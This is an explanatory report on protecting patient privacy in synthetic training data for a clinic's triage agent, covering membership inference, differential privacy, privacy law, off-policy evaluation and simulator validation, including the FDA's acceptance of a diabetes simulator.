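Memorisation happens when a model stores details of particular training examples and can reproduce them. If the clinic trained a caller model on its 50,000 recordings, a simulated caller might give a real caller's surname and street. The clinic could search the output for names and addresses, but other leaks are harder to detect.

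Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker usually must already have most of the record, and learns only whether it was included. That can still do harm. For example, if everyone in the dataset has the same disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how well this works on synthetic text. They used "canaries", records that researchers plant in training data so they can look for traces of them later. They prepared 1,000 canaries and added 12 copies each of about half to a collection of film reviews or news articles. Then they trained a language model on the collection and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size.

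Their best attack on the synthetic text counted pairs of neighbouring words, because a canary in the training data makes its own word pairs slightly more common in the output. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random canary that was in the data than to one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack reached 0.62 to 0.74 from the synthetic text alone, while an attacker with access to the model itself reached 0.91 to 0.999. (The paper's introduction gives the best results from text alone as 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news, slightly lower than its table.)

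This test was deliberately severe, since real records seldom appear 12 times and the attacker could compare the results with other models trained on nearly the same data. But it also shows that searching for copied sentences isn't enough, because the synthetic text hardly ever contained eight consecutive words from a canary, whether or not the model had trained on it. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) points out that many makers of synthetic data still base their privacy claims on ad hoc measures of similarity.

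The strangest canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but left almost no trace in the synthetic text, because a model writing ordinary film reviews rarely produces anything bizarre. A clinic shouldn't rely on this to protect its unusual patients, because a developer may ask the simulator for unusual cases.

Giving the developer a caller model is riskier than giving it only finished calls, but finished calls aren't enough for reinforcement learning. The clinic could keep the caller model on its own computers and let the agent talk to it remotely. The developer would see only the replies, and the clinic could limit how many it gets.

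### Two audits of health data

Two audits from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about synthetic health data. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) trained four generators of intensive-care records on MIMIC-IV, the hospital collection behind DiagGym, using nine measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. When a generator had trained on more than 500 samples, no privacy attack did better than guessing. With fewer samples, some attacks succeeded because the generators produced data too close to individual patients' records.

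Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that such data can be regarded as anonymous under conditions that the owner can check. However, two of their attacks often failed even when given the actual training data, so those attacks were a weak test. They also acknowledge that an audit gives only a lower bound on the risk, and they expect better attacks to reduce the safety margin.

Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, attacked synthetic data based on 4,323 cancer patients to identify whose records were in the training data. Each record showed how active 978 genes were. The attack measured whether a patient's record was closer to the nearest synthetic record or to the nearest record in a separate group of real patients. Its AUC was 0.825. When set to wrongly flag 1% of patients outside the training data, it correctly flagged 38% of those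 in it.

A stronger version first removed the main patterns in the data, such as those that distinguish one cancer from another, and then compared what was left. It reached an AUC of 0.895 and found 60% of the patients. However, Tucker and colleagues ran it only once, in a simpler test, and call the result indicative.

How much an attacker learns from such a result depends on what share of the people he tests were in the training data. If he tests 10,000 people and 100 of them were in the data, at the 38% rate he flags 38 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 28% of the people he flags were in the data. If half of the people he tests were in the data, about 97% of those he flags were.

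The generators in the gene study trained on random halves of the data, about 2,160 patients each. That is far more than the 500 that seemed to be enough for intensive-care records. On 1,089 breast cancer patients, the same basic attack did worse, finding 20% at the same setting, although it had no separate group of real patients for comparison. So we can't tell from the number of records alone whether a generator is safe. The clinic would have to audit its own caller model, especially if it trained a separate one on its 500 emergencies.

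### Differential privacy

An audit covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit that holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It restricts how much one record can change what the owner releases:

Pr[Q(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Q(D′) ∈ O] + δ

D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, for example the clinic's calls with and without the heart attack call. Q is the procedure that turns a dataset into a release, such as training a caller model and generating calls with it. The procedure must involve chance. O is any set of possible releases, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in a million.

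ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If δ is negligible, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This also limits membership inference. The table shows the largest share of training records that any attack could find while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders:

| ε | e^ε | Most records an attack could find |
|---|---|---|
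| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% |

With an ε of 0.1, the attacker can do little better than guess, while an ε of 10 guarantees almost nothing by this measure. According to Zhumagambetov and colleagues, Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and at most about 1.1. Developers of AI models often use 8 or 10 because smaller values worsen their results.

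The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each record pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction. DP-SGD limits the size of each push and then adds random noise to the total. If g is a record's push and C is the limit, the record contributes

g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the size of the push. With C = 1, a strange call that would have pushed with a force of 5 contributes only a fifth of its push, and the noise helps to hide even that. Once training is finished, the owner can generate any amount of data from the model without using up more of the budget.

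The guarantee applies to whatever the owner counts as one record. If the clinic protects each call with ε = 1 and a patient has phoned ten times, ε for all the patient's calls together is about 10. If it instead protects each turn with ε = 1, ε for a 20-turn call is about 20.

The guarantee also makes rare cases harder to learn. Suppose only three of the 50,000 callers had an unusual form of heart attack. With ε = 0.1, their three calls can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.35, so the simulator will learn almost nothing from them. A simulator needs real records most for cases like these, because a language model is less likely to have learned about them from public text.

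Differential privacy also does not hide what many records have in common. Zhumagambetov and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to heart disease. The method protects each participant but does not hide the link. This suits medical research, which aims to find such links, but it is a problem for a bank. If the bank blocks every foreign transfer above a certain amount, thousands of records reflect that limit. A fraudster could then learn the limit from synthetic records even if they protect every customer's privacy.

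Mistakes in applying differential privacy can also expose personal information. Zhumagambetov and colleagues report that auditors found real names, telephone numbers and email addresses from public company filings in synthetic financial data with a claimed ε of 8. One possible reason is that the same names appeared in many filings, while the guarantee covered only one filing at a time.

### PrivORL and private trajectories

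Most work on differential privacy concerns tables, images or text. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded steps without practising in the environment. The system produces synthetic records for this training.

PrivORL uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise step by step. The model first trains on public data from similar tasks. During this training, PrivORL replaces 30% of the public examples in each batch with the most unfamiliar examples the model has produced so far, to make the final data more varied. The model then trains on the sensitive data with DP-SGD.

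One version generates single steps, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Another generates whole trajectories by cutting them into fragments and producing each fragment from the last step of the previous one. To protect the whole trajectory, it combines the training updates from all of a trajectory's fragments, then limits the size of the combined update.

Gong and colleagues trained agents with three methods on real and synthetic data and tested them in the original environments. The scores are averages on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

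| Task | Real data | Synthetic steps, ε = 10 | Synthetic steps, ε = 1 | Synthetic trajectories, ε = 10 | Synthetic trajectories, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through mazes | 78.6 | 69.3 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 22.7 | 13.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Running with a two-legged robot | 52.5 | 43.6 | 30.4 | – | – |

With ε = 10, agents trained on synthetic steps did 88% as well in the mazes as agents trained on real data, but agents trained on synthetic trajectories did only 53% as well. One reason is probably the smaller number of trajectories. The maze data contained one to four million steps but only about 2,000 to 8,000 trajectories, and hiding each record takes more noise when there are fewer records. This result is discouraging for the clinic because each of its calls is a trajectory.

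Gong and colleagues generated between 0.1 million and 5 million synthetic steps with ε = 10 and trained agents on them with one of the three methods. As the amount of data increased, the average score across five tasks rose from 32.7 to 66.5, close to the 67.7 that the same method achieved with real data. In the kitchen, however, the score peaked at 25.5 with one million steps and then fell to 17.3, compared with 40.0 for real data. They did not repeat this experiment with whole trajectories.

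They also attacked the version that generates single steps, giving the attacker access to the model. When the attack was set to wrongly flag 1% of records outside the training data, it found 86% of the training records in the kitchen and running tasks if the model had no privacy protection. With protection at ε = 10, it found between 0.6% and 1.9% across all the tasks, about the same as guessing. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 does not rule out an attack that finds almost all of them. The evidence for protection here therefore comes from the failure of this attack, and a better one might succeed.

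All the tasks are standard benchmarks for controlling simulated robots, and none of the data concerns a real person. Each step in the mazes consists of 11 numbers, which is much simpler than a caller's description of his symptoms. PrivORL also needs similar public data for its first stage. When the model was trained only on other mazes, agents trained on its data scored below 8, so the sensitive data was essential too. The clinic might use invented calls as its public data, but nobody has shown that this would work.

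### The law in late 2026

Calling data synthetic doesn't exempt it from privacy law. *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026), an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, notes that most data protection laws don't mention synthetic data. The ordinary rules on personal data therefore apply.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable living person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Synthetic data is anonymous and outside the regulation if no real person can be identified from it by those means. A simulated call in which the caller gives a real patient's address clearly does not meet this condition.

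The test also applies to models. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. An audit like the one on gene data would count against a claim that a model is anonymous. If every attack in an audit failed, that would support the claim, but a regulator could still disagree.

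Even if the output is anonymous, building the simulator involves processing personal data. The clinic needs a legal basis for using its recordings, and using health data also requires an exception under Article 9. A developer who invents callers from public statistics avoids this problem.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively. This condition covers only that use of sensitive data, although Momha writes that the Act requires organizations to explore synthetic alternatives before processing personal data. The article doesn't make synthetic data the default for training or establish that it is anonymous. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the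 Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's original proposal for that law moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems, but kept the condition about synthetic data.

The privacy rule under the US health-insurance law HIPAA covers most healthcare providers and insurers. It allows them to share health data freely once it is de-identified. Either a qualified expert must determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the data's owner must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and exact dates, and not know that the rest could still identify someone. The list includes voice prints, so the clinic would probably have to share transcripts instead of recordings. HIPAA has no separate category for synthetic data, so data generated from patient records has to meet the same standard. Since January 2026, California has also required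 developers of generative AI to publicly disclose their use of synthetic data, as Momha reports.

Contracts can be stricter than the law. MIMIC-IV contains only de-identified records, but researchers must still sign an agreement not to pass them on. PhysioNet, which distributes them, advises researchers to treat datasets and models derived from such records as sensitive, and to share them only on PhysioNet under the same agreement. Zhumagambetov and colleagues plan to store their synthetic patients that way, even though they conclude that such data can be anonymous. A developer who wants to use a simulator trained on MIMIC-IV in a commercial product should therefore check the agreement first.

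### Using the records without releasing them

Record owners also have alternatives to simulation, such as de-identification, secure research environments and federated learning. Each lets an agent learn from what real callers said and how nurses responded, including things that nobody thought to put in a simulator. But none shows what a caller would have said if the nurse had asked a different question.

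De-identification gives the developer real conversations to read. Its staff could notice that callers with chest pain often begin by apologizing, and could check the agent's mistakes against the original words. But some people remain identifiable. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe a researcher who compared hospital records from Washington State with 81 news stories about people in hospital. The records had no names or addresses, but she matched 35 of the stories to exactly one patient each, and the state then restricted access. Removing more detail reduces this risk but also removes facts that an agent may need, such as a caller's job or recent journey, which can explain his symptoms as well as identify him.

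In a secure research environment, approved researchers work with the records on computers that the owner controls, and staff check whatever leaves. The developer can use the full recordings there, with their dates, voices and rare cases, and can see how common each complaint is. The developer can also test an agent on real records. However, the owner has to vet the researchers and provide computers powerful enough to train a language model, which a single clinic may not be able to afford. Like a simulator, the finished agent may have memorized some of the calls, so the clinic would have to audit it or train it with differential privacy before it leaves the environment.

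Federated learning keeps the records with several owners and moves the model instead. Each clinic trains a copy on its own calls and sends back only the changed internal numbers. A central computer then combines the copies, usually as a weighted average:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from clinic k, nₖ is the number of calls at that clinic and n is the total across all clinics. If three clinics have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 calls, their copies get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined model goes back to the clinics, and the process repeats.

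The main advantage over a single clinic's data is that the model learns from more rare cases. If 1% of calls are emergencies everywhere, the three clinics have 1,000 emergency calls between them instead of 500. But every clinic needs suitable computers and has to store and label its calls in the same way. When the model makes strange mistakes, the developer can't read the calls to find out why. The numbers that the clinics send can also reveal something about their calls, so federated learning often needs differential privacy, which adds noise, or encryption, which adds computation.

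The clinic could also combine these methods with simulation. It could build the caller model inside a secure environment, from its own calls alone or jointly with other clinics through federated learning, and let the developer's agent practise there. The agent could then ask questions that no nurse had asked, and the recordings would stay where they are. The clinic would still need a legal basis for using the calls and would have to pay for the computers for as long as the agent trained.

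## How can a substitute be tested when the records cannot leave their owner?

A clinic that can't release its recordings can still test the developer's agent on them. The developer sends the finished agent, and the clinic installs it on its own computers with no outside connection. The clinic then runs the agent on the recorded calls and compares its decisions with what happened to the callers. It sends back only totals, which might show that the agent missed 25 of the 500 emergencies, 14 of them in women, and would have sent 900 unnecessary ambulances. Running an agent takes far less computing power than training one, and the agent can't memorize the calls because it doesn't learn from them.

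Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If the developer could ask for results with and without the callers from one village, the difference might describe a single household. The clinic should agree on the list of totals with the developer in advance and leave out any that cover only a few callers.

The clinic should also limit how many versions of the agent the developer can send. Suppose 20 versions all truly miss 5% of emergencies, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will miss 25 of the 500 emergencies, but the luckiest will miss only about 16. The developer will pick that one and report a miss rate of 3%. To prevent this, the clinic can hold back some calls for a single final test.

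The developer also can't read the calls that went wrong, but a nurse can read them and describe what happened. She might report that in ten of the 25 missed emergencies, the caller complained mainly of exhaustion and the agent never asked about chest pain. The developer can write new case cards from that description.

### From old calls to live ones

The easiest test to run is replay on past cases. The agent reads a recorded call up to the nurse's decision, then assigns its own level of urgency. This shows whether it understands real callers, whether it does worse with some groups, and whether it can handle a database that lists the same woman twice. If it does badly, the clinic can stop before the agent has affected anyone.

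In silent running, the agent follows live calls while a nurse handles them, and nobody sees its decisions until afterwards. This can expose timing problems that replay hides. For example, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment in intensive care, had some laboratory results before a doctor would have had them, because it worked from completed records. Silent running also shows whether the agent can follow a caller on a bad line, and whether callers have changed since the clinic made the recordings. But it can't show how a call would go if the agent asked the questions, because the nurse still asks them all.

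Real callers first hear the agent's own questions in supervised use. A nurse either listens and can take over at any moment, or decides whether to ask each question the agent suggests. The clinic can now see how callers answer questions that no nurse used to ask, how many hang up, and how often the nurse has to step in.

Supervised use tests the nurse and the agent together. She may trust the agent and miss its errors, or overrule good advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice like the AI Clinician's, points out that recommendations help only if clinicians act on them. To find out whether the agent helps callers, the clinic would have to randomly assign calls to nurses with and without it and compare the callers' outcomes.

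In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, and most work in the field still relies on past records or hasn't reached patients. They argue that models meant to support treatment decisions need stronger evidence than those that only forecast an illness, and that this evidence should include tests on new patients in several hospitals.

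### Estimating what would have happened

The main limit of replay is that nobody knows how a caller would have answered a different question, and more recordings won't remove it. Qiu and colleagues ran DiagAgent's whole consultations in their own simulator for the same reason.

Off-policy evaluation tries to get around this limit with statistics. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy from decisions that people made under an old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which people happened to do what the new policy recommends:

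V̂ = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Rₙ

wₙ = the product, over all decisions in record n, of πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here N is the number of records, Rₙ is the result of record n and wₙ is its weight. For each recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, πₑ is the probability that the new policy would choose it and π_b is the probability that the staff would. If nurses send an ambulance to one in five callers with a certain complaint and the new policy would always send one, each call where the nurses sent an ambulance has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 0.

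Long records are a problem because the ratios multiply. If the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, a record gets a weight of zero when the staff chose differently at any turn. Suppose the agent and the nurse choose the same question 80% of the time. They would agree throughout only 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of 20-turn calls. About 580 of the clinic's 50,000 calls would then get a nonzero weight, including about six emergencies.

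Nobody knows π_b exactly either, so researchers have to estimate it. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes estimates of the AI Clinician's value that used four models of how doctors choose treatments.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician chooses drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat these patients with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the hospital collection behind DiagGym. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and let the system choose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

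Researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of performance, and applied it to the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice, but the AI Clinician had not treated any of the patients in these records.

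A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how such estimates can mislead. Three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician also worked on that paper. The team trained a similar system on MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients were also atypical, with an average of 3.7 four-hour periods in intensive care, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, the estimate could use only 167 patients.

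With one version of importance sampling, the policy that seemed best was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The estimate for that policy used only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with.

Weighting can correct for this only if doctors also left some severely ill patients untreated. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 50 severely ill. Doctors leave 40 mild cases and one severe case untreated, and two of the 40 mild patients die. Each untreated mild case gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and the severe case gets a weight of 50. The estimated death rate without treatment is then (2 × 1.25 + 50)/100 = 52.5% if the severely ill patient dies and 2.5% if he survives. If doctors had treated all 50 severe cases, a version of the estimate that divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients would give 5%, based entirely on mild cases.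 *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also warns that withholding treatment can look good for this reason, and avoids off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice isn't strong evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses a policy could recommend were also tiny compared with the largest ones, so almost any policy seemed to work best when doctors' doses had matched its advice.

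Jeter and colleagues raised several of these problems in a critique of the AI Clinician. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that a preference for healthy, untreated patients can't explain their system's score, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

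The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician simply learned to withhold treatment. But in the other 237 states, at most 5% of patients had received what it recommended, so its score could still depend on a small and unusual group. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that the records support few conclusions where the AI Clinician and the doctors differ, which is where its advice would matter. They also wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

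The same reply reports a test of the patient model that the AI Clinician had learned from the records. Of 2.5 million patients simulated under the doctors' own policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data. The match is close, but the test covers only the treatment already in the records.

Newer methods avoid only some of these problems. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drug treatment in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, but importance sampling left an effective sample of about 94. The study therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total score that would follow each decision under the new policy. At first the AI policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002).

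The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were after three months, which in turn depended on how severe their strokes had been. Rhee used a second model to predict outcomes from the patients' condition on arrival, and subtracted these predictions from the reward. The advantage then fell to 0.0025 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). A standard check for unrecorded influences on treatment had missed the problem because the fault was in the reward. Rhee estimates that the subtraction also hides about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the fall.

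Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". The clinic might use off-policy evaluation to decide whether nurses should ask about breathing earlier in the call, if some of them already do. It can't use this method to evaluate an agent that conducts the whole call differently from the nurses.

### How many cases are enough?

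If an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that makes no serious errors in 300 cases could therefore still make one in every 100 cases. Over 50,000 calls, that would be 500 serious errors.

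The cases also have to include enough of the events the clinic is worried about. A random sample of 300 calls contains about three emergencies. If the agent recognizes all three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. If it recognizes all 500 recorded emergencies, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

Comparing two agents takes even more cases. Suppose one is right in 88% of cases and the other in 85%. The number needed for each agent is

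n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.03²

which is about 2,000. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Replay needs fewer calls because both agents can judge the same ones. If the better agent alone is right on 6% of calls and the worse agent alone is right on 3%, about 780 calls are enough. In supervised use, each caller speaks to only one agent, so the clinic needs the full 2,000 calls for each agent.

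Missed emergencies are even harder to measure. Distinguishing a miss rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 emergencies per agent, which means about 43,000 ordinary calls. The clinic already has 500 emergencies on record, so it could make this comparison by replay. It would struggle to collect enough emergencies in supervised use, which is the only one of the three tests that covers how the agent questions real callers.

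### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

The strongest precedent for accepting simulated results comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas uses a sensor under the skin to measure blood sugar and an algorithm to adjust an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), so developers had to test these algorithms on animals before people.

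Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace test animals. It has 300 virtual patients, with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. A set of equations with 26 adjustable parameters describes how each patient's body handles sugar and insulin. Other models simulate sensor errors and the delay before insulin from a pump reaches the blood.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in testing the control algorithms. That April, the FDA permitted a clinical trial of an artificial pancreas based only on simulated tests. According to slides by Kovatchev (2019), one of the developers, the accepted scope was approximating how people use glucose and insulin, how sensors perform, and how insulin enters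 the body from under the skin.

The evidence came from measurements of real people. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the researchers based the underlying model on 204 healthy people, for whom they had estimated how fast glucose entered and left the blood. Kovatchev and colleagues then made three checks. The virtual patients' responses to insulin had to vary as much as real patients' responses did. The simulator also had to reproduce the glucose readings of children in a clinical study, and of adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered.

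The acceptance did not extend to replacing human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 version left out changes over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner.

In the human trials of the artificial pancreas that followed, real patients had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual ones, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014). The simulator had underestimated the danger that the trials were meant to guard against, even though its developers had checked it against hypoglycaemia in real adults. The developers improved the model, and the FDA accepted a new version in 2013. *The UVA/Padova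 Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version, which extended the simulator from single meals to whole days.

Researchers still disagree about how far simulation can replace animal testing. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, states that nobody has used animal experiments to design artificial pancreas algorithms since 2008. But *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that tests on living animals should come before human trials, because simulations can't include every disturbance a device will meet.

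The FDA's acceptance of one version of a simulator for one purpose doesn't automatically cover copies of it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* cites the FDA's decision in support of an insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning, but tests the controller on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation of the simulator.

The clinic's simulated callers are much harder to check than the virtual diabetes patients. The diabetes simulator mainly has to predict one quantity, which a sensor can measure in a real patient every few minutes. The clinic has no comparable way to measure whether a frightened man would have mentioned his arm. It could still accept simulated calls for a similarly limited purpose, such as deciding which agents are good enough for replay.

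### What the FDA asks of simulations and AI models

The FDA has general guidance on this kind of evidence but treats simulations and AI models separately. Its November 2023 guidance covers computer simulations in applications for medical devices, and its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

Under both, a developer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The amount of evidence needed then depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Both are high in one example from the 2025 draft, where a model alone decides whether people in a drug trial are monitored in hospital or as outpatients, and the drug can have life-threatening side effects.

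The two documents differ mainly in the models they cover and the evidence they emphasize:

| | Simulation guidance, 2023 | AI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models based on physics or physiology, such as the diabetes simulator | AI models used in decisions about drugs |
| Main exclusion | Models that only learn from data | Drug discovery, and office work that doesn't affect patients or study results |
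| Typical evidence | Correct calculations, and agreement with laboratory, animal or human measurements | Suitable training data, separate test data, and continued checks after the model enters use |

A caller simulator built on a language model seems to fall outside both, because it was trained on data and does not involve drugs. The clinic's agent may count as a medical device, in which case a separate FDA draft on device software that uses AI is more relevant.

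The reasoning about risk still applies to the clinic. A mistake wastes little more than time if the developer uses simulated calls only to choose which version to send for replay. But if the clinic uses the same calls to justify skipping silent running, a mistake could kill a caller, so the clinic should demand far better evidence that the calls are realistic.

### What should the developer report?

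A clinic or regulator can judge a simulated substitute only if the developer discloses how it was made and how it did on real cases. The developer of the clinic's agent might report the following:

| Subject | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's sources | Where its facts came from, which language models it used, and any use of real records | Symptoms from published studies; callers' replies from a named model; no recordings |
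| Reward's authors | The full formula, and who chose each value and why | The medical director counted a missed emergency as 99 needless ambulances after consulting the ambulance service |
| Filter's error rates | The shares of right and wrong trajectories that pass, and how people checked them | 90% of right calls and 10% of wrong calls pass, judging by a nurse's review of 400 |
| Results on real cases | The kind of test, the number of cases, the errors by group and the number of versions tried | Replay; 25 of 500 emergencies missed, a rate of 5% (95% interval 3% to 7%); one version tried |

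To estimate the filter's error rates, somebody has to read discarded calls as well as kept ones. In the earlier example, the filter kept 2,600 calls, of which 1,800 were right, and discarded 7,400, of which 200 were right, so it passed 90% of the right calls. If a nurse reads 200 of the discarded calls, she'll find about five that were right. From that sample, the total number of right calls among the 7,400 could be anywhere from about 60 to 420, and the share of right calls that pass could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The developer should report this range along with the 90%.

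A report of results on real cases should list the failures and identify any groups too small to judge. If only 12 of the 500 emergencies involved callers who spoke through an interpreter, and the agent recognized all 12, its miss rate for these callers could still be as high as 22%. The clinic could have a nurse take those calls until it has tested the agent on more of them.
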